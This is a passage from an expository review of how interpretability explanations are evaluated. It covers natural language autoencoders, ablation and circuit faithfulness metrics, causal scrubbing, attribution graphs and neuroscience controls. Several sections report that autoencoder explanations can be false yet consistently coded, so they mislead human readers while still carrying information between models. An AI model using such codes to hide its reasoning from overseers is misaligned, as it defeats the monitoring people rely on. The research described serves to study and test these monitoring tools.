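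A language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests without an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore looked for information that a model has but fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. This is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information from the activations. The advantage may not hold for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

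Explanations with higher FVE did not always contain more of this information. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures of NLA performance improved in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400 rounds, the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. They interpret this as the verbalizer replacing such information with details that were less useful to a reader but more useful to the reconstructor.

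The explanations also contain many false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one case, the text gave a musician's stage name and real name. The explanation correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but gave several invented ones.

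Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three open models. As FVE rose, so did an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. But the explanations also became better at distinguishing a text from a very similar one that gives a different answer to some question. At the start of training, the judge's probability for the correct answer was about two to three times as high when it read the right explanation as when it read the similar text's explanation. Within a few hundred updates, it was three to eleven times as high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for their Claude NLAs, so the rise in the index may depend on the model or how it was trained.

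### Starting from false explanations

Claude's guesses in the warm start mostly describe the text, so an NLA might learn to imitate Claude rather than to read activations. In July 2026, Zhang and Turner tested this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* by changing the guesses while keeping the rest of the training the same. They used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 documents.

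First they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into its descriptions, a theme that should have been harder to remove. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage. Explanations have a limited length, and words that don't help rebuild the activation take up space.

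In the main experiment, Claude identified the important features of each text but wrote false statements related to them. For a text advertising a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Zhang and Turner trained one NLA on such statements and a control on ordinary guesses, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in each NLA's explanations of 1,000 new texts. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody can check directly whether it is true of the model's thinking.

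| Warm start | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False statements | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, with FVEs of 0.68 and 0.70, although the control made about eleven times as many plausible claims. Nobody could tell from those scores alone which NLA had started from falsehoods. Training on reconstruction did almost nothing to correct those falsehoods, and it made the control less accurate.

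### How false explanations can rebuild activations

Zhang and Turner offer two possible reasons. One is that a few true details are enough. Even when writing falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last token strongly shapes the activation at that position. NLA explanations for open models usually end with a paragraph about this token. According to earlier work they cite, removing that paragraph greatly increases the reconstruction error, while removing the other two paragraphs hardly changes it. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's guesses, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 rounds.

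Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with Qwen3-8B. They trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA they compared it with reached about 0.8. If 0.64 is the floor, that NLA achieved only about 44% of the possible improvement over it.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much single claims matter in explanations from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. He replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and reran the reconstructor. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This probably understates how many claims matter, because the same kind of test often missed information known to be present. Still, paraphrasing an explanation did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the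 general subject matters much more than the particular facts.

The other possible reason is that false claims can be informative if they are false in a consistent way. If the verbalizer always attributes Latin American crafts to Portugal, the reconstructor can learn that "Portuguese" in a description of a craft means "Latin American". The explanation misleads a human reader but still works as a code between the two models.

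Dingeto observed such codes in all five runs with standard training on small artificial tasks where the true content of every activation was known. With the reconstructor that had trained alongside the verbalizer, 53% to 89% of the claims in the affected positions mattered for reconstruction. With an independently trained reconstructor, 8% to 23% did, while true claims still mattered.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the information was not in the exact wording. But paraphrasing or translating "Portuguese" preserves its meaning, so these tests would not detect a code made of consistent falsehoods. Replacing the reconstructor with an independent one is a better test for such a code.

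Both reasons apply because the reconstructor only needs to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can do this without correctly describing what the activation does, much as a catalogue number identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev's version, whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time but were worse than simple linear probes at classifying the same activations.

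### Rewarding more than a close match

Part of the problem may come from asking for a single best reconstruction. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point in any of four directions, which we can call north, south, east and west. The explanation "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the explanation doesn't improve the expected score.

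Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the reconstructor can tell from "east or west" that the answer is east. On the three models they trained, most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, but the share was 61% to 73%, compared with 78% to 84% for ordinary NLAs, and the explanations were about as useful.

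Bazzani and Mossing instead added a direct reward for accuracy. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model checked the claims against the text and its likely continuations. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors mainly by becoming vague. The checker also could not judge claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them.

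### Themes, details and edited explanations

Zhang and Turner's experiment covers one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the false start at the scale of Claude. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes many more accurate claims. According to figures Zhang and Turner quote, it is right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. One of its errors was to name a specific chronicle that a text about Korean historical records never mentioned.

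Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found other signs that help tell true claims from false ones. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore advises reading explanations for their themes and checking any finding by other methods. Anthropic has used NLAs this way in safety audits.

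All these checks concern the text that the model read. To test a claim about the model's own plans, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and observed the effect on its behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the NLA's explanation suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation:

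h_new = h + α‖h‖ × (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Simply replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for a different layer.

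In the rhyme experiment, the edit contained the word the model went on to produce, so it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not appear when they used Anthropic's public service.

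Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which adding the vector works like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The model would respond the same way whether the original activation held a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer.

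Successful steering is also weak evidence that the rest of an explanation is accurate. The explanation for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Both the original and edited explanations contained the phrase, so subtracting one reconstruction from the other removed most of its effect, and the steering could still work.

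## Changing the network and checking what the explanation predicts

A component can track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys" with "is" or "are". Two of its neurons, P and Q, both have an activation of 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. The model's preference for "are" over "is" equals 6P − 3, so Q has no effect on it. The explanation "fires on plural subjects" predicts both neurons' activations with a correlation of 1, and testing on more held-out text can't distinguish the neurons because their activations are always equal. Changing the activations can. Setting P to 0 on "The keys" lowers the preference from +3 to −3, so the model writes "is", while setting Q to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

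Intervention is a stronger test because it creates combinations of activations that ordinary text never produces. It applies only to explanations that claim an effect, such as "makes the model choose a plural verb". A null result can also be hard to interpret. If the preference were 6 × max(P, Q) − 3, setting either neuron alone to 0 would change nothing, although the two together control the verb.

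### Ablation and activation patching

Most of these tests replace a component's activation and measure the change in some quantity m that describes the output. A common choice for m is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct token's logit minus a wrong one's. For a component c and an input x,

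effect of c = m(x) − m(x, with c set to a replacement value)

An ablation replaces c's activation with a value meant to delete the information c carries. That value can be zero, c's average activation over a dataset, or c's activation on another input (resampling). Activation patching is a form of resampling in which the other input x′ differs from x in one chosen respect, for example "The key" instead of "The keys".

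*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for resampling. Calling a component unimportant usually means that the task doesn't depend on what the component encodes about the particular input. Resampling tests exactly this, because the component keeps its normal range of values but loses any connection to the right answer. Replacing a component's values with zeros or averages can instead give later layers values they never normally receive. For instance, a neuron that is always either −1 or 1 might average 0, a value it never takes.

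Patching every connection in a large model takes too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients:

effect of c ≈ (c(x) − c(x′)) × ∂m/∂c

For neuron P, this gives (1 − 0) × 6 = 6, which equals the drop from +3 to −3. The match is exact here only because the preference is linear in P. A more accurate version averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

### Circuit faithfulness

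To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the rest still performs the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define circuit faithfulness as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the full network, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. The formula has the same form as loss recovered. The fully ablated network provides the floor, and the full network takes the place of the ceiling.

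A model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In a hypothetical network, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the sum of 3.0 from attention head A, 2.0 from head B, −1.5 from head C, and 0.5 from everything else. The full network's difference is 4.0, and ablating everything leaves 0.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Logit difference of the rest |
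|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| A and B | 5.0 | 1.25 | −1.0 |
| A, B and C | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Whole network | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The circuit of A and B scores 125% because it omits a head that works against the correct answer. GPT-2 small's real circuit for this task contains such heads. No model can really exceed a noise ceiling, but 100% here is only the full network's performance, which part of the network can exceed. A score of 125% therefore shows that the circuit is missing something, just as 75% does.

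The last column leads to a second measure, completeness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ablate the circuit itself and compute the same ratio for what remains. A perfect score is 0. In the hypothetical network, completeness always equals 1 minus faithfulness, so it adds no information. In real networks, other components may do the same job as the circuit, so the circuit and the remainder could both score close to 1. On sentences that require a verb to agree with its subject, a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

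### The same circuit under different ablations

The floor also depends on the type of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example of a model that has to identify whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, which is about what guessing would achieve. When they resampled the activations from prompts about athletes in a different sport, it was never right, because the replacements contained information about the wrong sport.

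They identified six choices in designing such tests, including the replacement value and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Seven published studies had each combined these choices differently. They then varied the choices for the GPT-2 circuit that picks out the recipient, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Replacing values with resampled ones generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token also generally gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the original study specified. The version closest to the original claim, which specified both connections and token positions, had a median score well above 100%.

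The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the averages gives 2.0/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In the real data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

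Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit scores well only if it includes the step that produces this information. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

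Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a tiny network, taken from an earlier study, that follows a known program. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input, so the true circuit needs this connection if the test uses zeros but not if it uses resampling. In the earlier study, three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network. The methods used resampling, but the circuit treated as correct was the one for zeros. When Miller and colleagues made all three methods work with connections and compared the results with the correct circuit for resampling, every method recovered it perfectly.

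### Comparing methods for finding circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in *MIB*, fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods. It specifies the inputs for patching and keeps one test set private. A method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. This stops it from winning simply by choosing a convenient size, and leads to two scores:

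- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It rewards components that help the model do the task, so 125% counts as better than 100%.
- The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1. It treats 125% and 75% as equally wrong, and its best value is 0.

If A, B, C and everything else each made up a quarter of the hypothetical network, adding them in that order would give a performance ratio of 0.84 and a distance of 0.28.

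Random circuits are a more useful floor than the fully ablated network. Their distances were between 0.68 and 0.75 on every task. The best method overall, which uses the averaged gradient estimate, had distances from 0.00 to 0.22, with the largest for Llama-3.1-8B on hard science questions.

These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, but not whether it has the right connections. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a network to contain a known circuit and measured the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. The leading methods scored 0.71 to 0.81, and random ranking scored 0.44. Exact patching of one connection at a time scored only 0.28, although its distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 was the best for that model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and because the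 effects of ablating single connections may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether a method finds the same circuit when the dataset is resampled. They used three standard tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each combination of task and model, they created 100 datasets by drawing examples from the original set with replacement, then used each dataset to search for a circuit. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either.

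The average index was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an index of 0.80, and drawing new examples from the same generator gave 0.79. Part of the variation comes from the network itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured a connection's effect exactly, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. With the gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

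Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. On a task where Llama has to name a year later than a given one, two settings of the same method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections. These disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so a researcher looking only at performance would consider them equally good. The two circuits shared only three connections, for a Jaccard index of 0.086.

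Some of this instability may come from using poor circuits, which gave a different answer from the full model 44% of the time on average across the resampled datasets. The index also gives trivial and crucial connections equal weight, so the crucial ones could be stable even when the index is low. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Stability may also help performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, lists discarding components with unstable effects among the most effective strategies.

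### Interchange interventions

Circuit faithfulness shows whether a set of components is enough for a task, but it doesn't test what any of them represents. Interchange interventions do. Researchers write down an algorithm H that the network might follow, choose one of its variables X, and identify features Π in the network that might store X. They run the network on a base input b, but give Π the values that it has on another input c. They then make the same exchange in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree:

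IIA = share of pairs (b, c) with N(b, with Π from c) = H(b, with X from c)

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory, in which a good explanation is an algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network.

Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding 17 and 25 by carrying the one. A second sum, 30 + 47, involves no carrying. If the algorithm takes its carry variable from the second sum, it produces 32 instead of 42. If the chosen features store the carry, the network should also produce 32 when those features are given their values from the second sum.

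The choice of pairs affects the floor. In about half of all randomly chosen pairs of two-digit sums, both sums have the same carry value. Exchanging it leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged, so features with no effect would score about 50%. A fair test needs enough pairs in which the exchange should change the answer. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out such pairs.

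The test used only inputs that the model answered correctly. Exchanging the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at most 65% in any layer. Either carrying the one is at best a partial account of how this model adds, or the model doesn't store the carry in the places tested. The same methods reached 99% to 100% for the variable that holds the answer to an easy multiple-choice science question.

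SAE features did no better on the benchmark than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. For the answer variable in Gemma-2-2B, they averaged 70% across layers, compared with 82% for the ordinary dimensions. An SAE can reconstruct activations well without isolating the variables an algorithm needs.

### Huang and colleagues' intervention test

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test OpenAI's neuron explanations. They chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that together covered about 80,000 explanations. For each concept, they devised tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as giving the past tense of a verb or naming the capital of Canada.

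They ranked the neurons by explanation score, starting with those whose activations GPT-4 had predicted best, and intervened on anywhere from the top 1% to all of them. This was a different set of neurons from the 300 in their observational test. For comparison, they also ranked the neurons at random and by how selectively each one fired on the concept's words in the test prompts.

Editing neurons with high explanation scores had about as much effect as editing randomly chosen ones. The only exception was numbers, where the high-scoring neurons did better than random ones but still far worse than neurons chosen by their actual firing.

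Ranking neurons by their recorded activity still predicted their effects very well. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect of all the neurons. The explanations and their scores were the weak point because they came from general text and described each neuron loosely. The activity-based ranking did better partly because it used the test prompts themselves.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues found one, using a newer model and choosing the neuron by its estimated effect on the output. They multiplied the activation of one late neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by factors between 0 and 2 while the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" This could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. The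 neuron's automatic description was about the word "is" in references to state capitals, so it covered when the neuron fires but not how it affects the output.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one variable at a time, while causal scrubbing tests every claim in an explanation at once and produces a single score. The explanation must specify which components matter, what each one computes and which others it depends on. The test then changes whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant.

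Suppose that a network reads three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and a later component combines the results. For the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure is:

1. Start at the output and work backwards through the components that the explanation names.
2. For component A, draw another input that gives the same result for A's supposed check, such as (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Use A's activation on that input, and do the same for B with a separate draw.
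3. Give every component that the explanation omits its activation on a randomly drawn input. Also replace any inputs to A or B that supposedly don't matter.
4. Run the rest of the network, record the loss, and average over many repetitions.

If the explanation is right, the loss should stay about the same. Redwood Research reports the result on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct labels.

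They applied the method to a small network that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. In their explanation, two attention heads check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match and that the sequence starts with an opening one. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Versions of the explanation that spelled out the inputs to only one of these parts scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. The more detailed explanation scored lower because it permits more replacements, and each one can expose a mistake.

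These percentages look better than they should because the floor is so low. The original loss was 0.0003, so the network assigned a probability of about 0.9997 to the correct label. If half of the sequences are balanced, shuffling the labels makes half of these confident answers wrong. Each wrong answer has a loss of about 8.1, so the average loss is about 4.1. Always giving both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, which would score 83% on this scale. A score of 72% corresponds to a worse loss of about 1.1. Shuffled labels are still a reasonable floor for explaining why the network makes its particular guesses, but 72% does not mean that the explanation accounts for nearly three-quarters of the network's skill.

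The method was more useful for improving an explanation step by step. Redwood Research studied how a two-layer model performs induction, which means predicting B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. The standard account, in which the model looks for one earlier matching token, recovered 35% of the performance. When they expanded the account to include comparisons of three consecutive tokens and several other routes for information, it recovered 86%.

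Causal scrubbing cannot show which of two properties a component detects if they always occur together in the dataset. It also cannot test a replacement if no other input has the required property.

Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that it mainly contributed negative results, which led Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability. He considered the measure by far the most reasonable one available, but thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy examples. He suggested that others rarely used the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under such tests.

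### The claim that everything matters

Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, correctly objects that causal scrubbing would accept the trivial explanation that the whole model is relevant to every behaviour. If every component matters and depends on the complete input, the test cannot replace anything, so the loss stays the same and the score is 100%. Circuit faithfulness has the same problem, since the whole network always scores 1. Both measures test only whether an explanation includes enough, so they don't penalise it for including too much.

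A reply to Hubinger's post described experiments at Redwood Research with two remedies. One penalises explanations for their size, measured by how many dimensions of the model's internal vectors they use. The other lets an adversary add parts that are unimportant according to the explanation, and the explanation fails if adding them substantially changes the result.

The hypothetical network with heads A, B and C shows why both the adversary and the penalty are necessary. The circuit of A and B scores 125%, but an adversary can lower the score to 87.5% by adding C, which exposes the omission. The trivial explanation already includes the whole network, so the adversary has nothing to add and only the penalty counts against this explanation.

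How much the objection matters depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose "everything else" consists of 100 components, and an explanation's score is 1, minus its distance from perfect faithfulness, minus a fixed penalty per component. At a penalty of 0.01, the circuit of A, B and C scores 0.845 and the whole network scores −0.03. At 0.001, the circuit scores 0.872 and the whole network scores higher, at 0.897. The objection therefore doesn't refute causal scrubbing, but it means a score is informative only alongside the explanation's size. Nobody has a principled way to set the penalty. According to the reply itself, the two remedies would not address every concern.

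### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs explain how a model produces its output on a single prompt. To build them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks. The replacement works much like an SAE, except that its features predict these networks' output, and each feature can contribute to all later layers. With the replacement in place, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To make the test harder, they used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

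To study one prompt, researchers add the remaining errors back in and keep the attention patterns fixed at their original values. This guarantees that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. The graph shows the added errors as error nodes, which affect later steps but are themselves unexplained.

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on these nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt entirely through features. The completeness score looks at each node separately and measures how much of its input comes from features or words rather than errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. (Completeness here has a different meaning from the circuit measure of the same name, and its best value is 1.)

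Suppose 80% of the output's input comes from one feature and 20% from an error node, while the feature gets 60% of its input from the prompt and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The completeness score is higher because it averages over nodes, so later steps still count when there is an error early in the chain. Both scores are shares of a total rather than comparisons with the full model's performance, so they range from 0, for a graph that consists only of errors, to 1, for a graph without any.

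The scores describe the graph, but the original model might reach the same output in another way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the original model's activations along a feature's direction and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, because the method keeps the attention patterns fixed. A graph could therefore have a replacement score close to 1 and still omit the step that determined the answer.

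## Control experiments in which a wrong explanation scores well

Nobody knows in advance how a brain or a large language model works, so a high score alone cannot show that an explanation is right. But researchers can test the scoring procedure by applying it, unchanged, to cases where they know the answer, such as a network of known design, or where there is nothing to find, such as a network that has learned nothing. If wrong explanations score well there, a good score elsewhere is weak evidence.

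In the best-known example, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to depend on the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) attribute the mistake to not correcting for the number of comparisons. If each of 50,000 voxels has a one in a thousand chance of passing a test by luck, about 50 will pass.

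### Known networks in place of a brain

Networks with very different designs predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys about equally well. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found that the networks' scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.03 in three of four visual areas. Either the designs are equally good models of the brain, or the scores don't distinguish better models from worse ones. To test which is true, Han and colleagues replaced the recordings with activations from networks whose designs they knew.

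They used six image-recognition networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S is recurrent, so it feeds some of its activity back into earlier steps. The other two were a transformer and a network called MLP-Mixer. Each took a turn as the "brain":

1. Show the target network 3,200 images of computer-generated objects and record 3,000 units in one layer.
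2. Show a candidate network the same images, and fit a linear model that predicts each recorded unit from one of the candidate's layers.
3. Correlate the predictions with the real activations on held-out images. The candidate's score is the median over units, for its best layer.

The candidates always included a network with the same architecture as the target, trained from a different random seed (for MLP-Mixer, an exact copy of the target). The data had no noise and the correct architecture was among the candidates, so the conditions were far better than in any experiment on a brain.

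The right design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S, for example, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, so a researcher who trusted the score would have concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections, which it lacks. In some other layers, the right design's lead was not statistically significant. AlexNet also predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, so researchers could learn little more about design from a better brain score.

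Han and colleagues then tried to identify only the general type of network. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. At ten of the target layers, linear prediction scores did not differ significantly between the two types.

Centered kernel alignment, which compares how two networks' activations vary across the same images without fitting a prediction for each unit, gave the right design the highest score in every case in the six-network test, though sometimes narrowly. Images of textures and noise, which Brain-Score uses for the early visual areas, separated the designs less well than realistic images. There were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with about 3,000 images in each of the other sets, which may explain part of the difference.

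### A feature that contains no words

In 2021, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues reported that the language model GPT2-XL explained 100% of the explainable variance in one set of fMRI recordings. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed those recordings. Participants read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Because fMRI signals change slowly, neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever the words are.

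To measure how much this helped, Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that encodes only time. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that is high at the sentence's position in the experiment, lower at the positions of its neighbours in the same passage and zero everywhere else. With the shuffled split, this feature predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments. It accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

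Keeping each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The correlation between the layers' old and new scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. In another dataset, in which people listened to stories, the time feature scored over 100 times higher than GPT2-XL with the shuffled split. With whole stories held out, GPT2-XL did no better than chance. A noise ceiling does not reveal such a leak, because it only sets an upper limit on the score, regardless of how a model reaches it.

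The reanalysis also explained why GPT2-XL with random weights predicted brain activity well above chance, a result that had led some researchers to speculate that the transformer design itself makes a network more brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues showed that two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, accounted for 98% and 100% of what the untrained model explained. They had represented each sentence by the sum of its token vectors. These vectors share a positive component, so the sum grows with the length of the sentence. The model also adds a particular vector at each position in the text, so the sum contains information about where the sentence is in the passage.

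For the trained model, length and position accounted for 39% and 61% of the explained variance. Adding a fixed vector for each word's meaning raised this to 81% and 90%, and adding word senses and sentence structure raised it to 90% and 98%. Word meaning is a real part of language, so the trained model's score is less misleading than the untrained model's, but it is poor evidence that the brain combines words in context as GPT2-XL does. The recordings were also noisy and covered only 384 and 243 sentences, and GPT2-XL explained 3% to 4% of their total variance. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might add much more in datasets with more recordings per person.

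### Stricter tests of brain scores

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, requires a language model to pass four tests before calling it aligned with the brain:

- Its features must predict held-out recordings better than both a simple baseline and the best of several controls, such as random features, features shifted in time or features computed from shuffled words.
- Its pattern of similarity to different parts of the brain must resemble the pattern found between brain recordings.
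- Removing a supposed mechanism, such as the tracking of sentence structure, must harm the matching predictions more than others.
- Its score must be high enough relative to brain-to-brain reliability, which serves as the ceiling.

None of the 146 final combinations of model and data passed any of the four tests. Looser rules would have produced many successes. In the prediction test, 196 of 414 comparisons beat the baseline, but none of those 196 also beat the best control. Across the study, 809 scores reached at least a quarter of the ceiling before Jia took the controls into account.

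The procedure can detect a signal when one exists. An artificial signal that Jia added to simulated data passed all four tests, and in one dataset, repeated brain recordings passed the second test when they replaced a language model. But the study is weak evidence against the high brain scores in other work. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation, so most of the models' wins over the baseline apparently occurred because the baseline did even worse. The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 final results came from a single dataset. Jia also acknowledges that some controls retain real information about language, so a model that loses to them may still have captured something.

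### Networks with random weights

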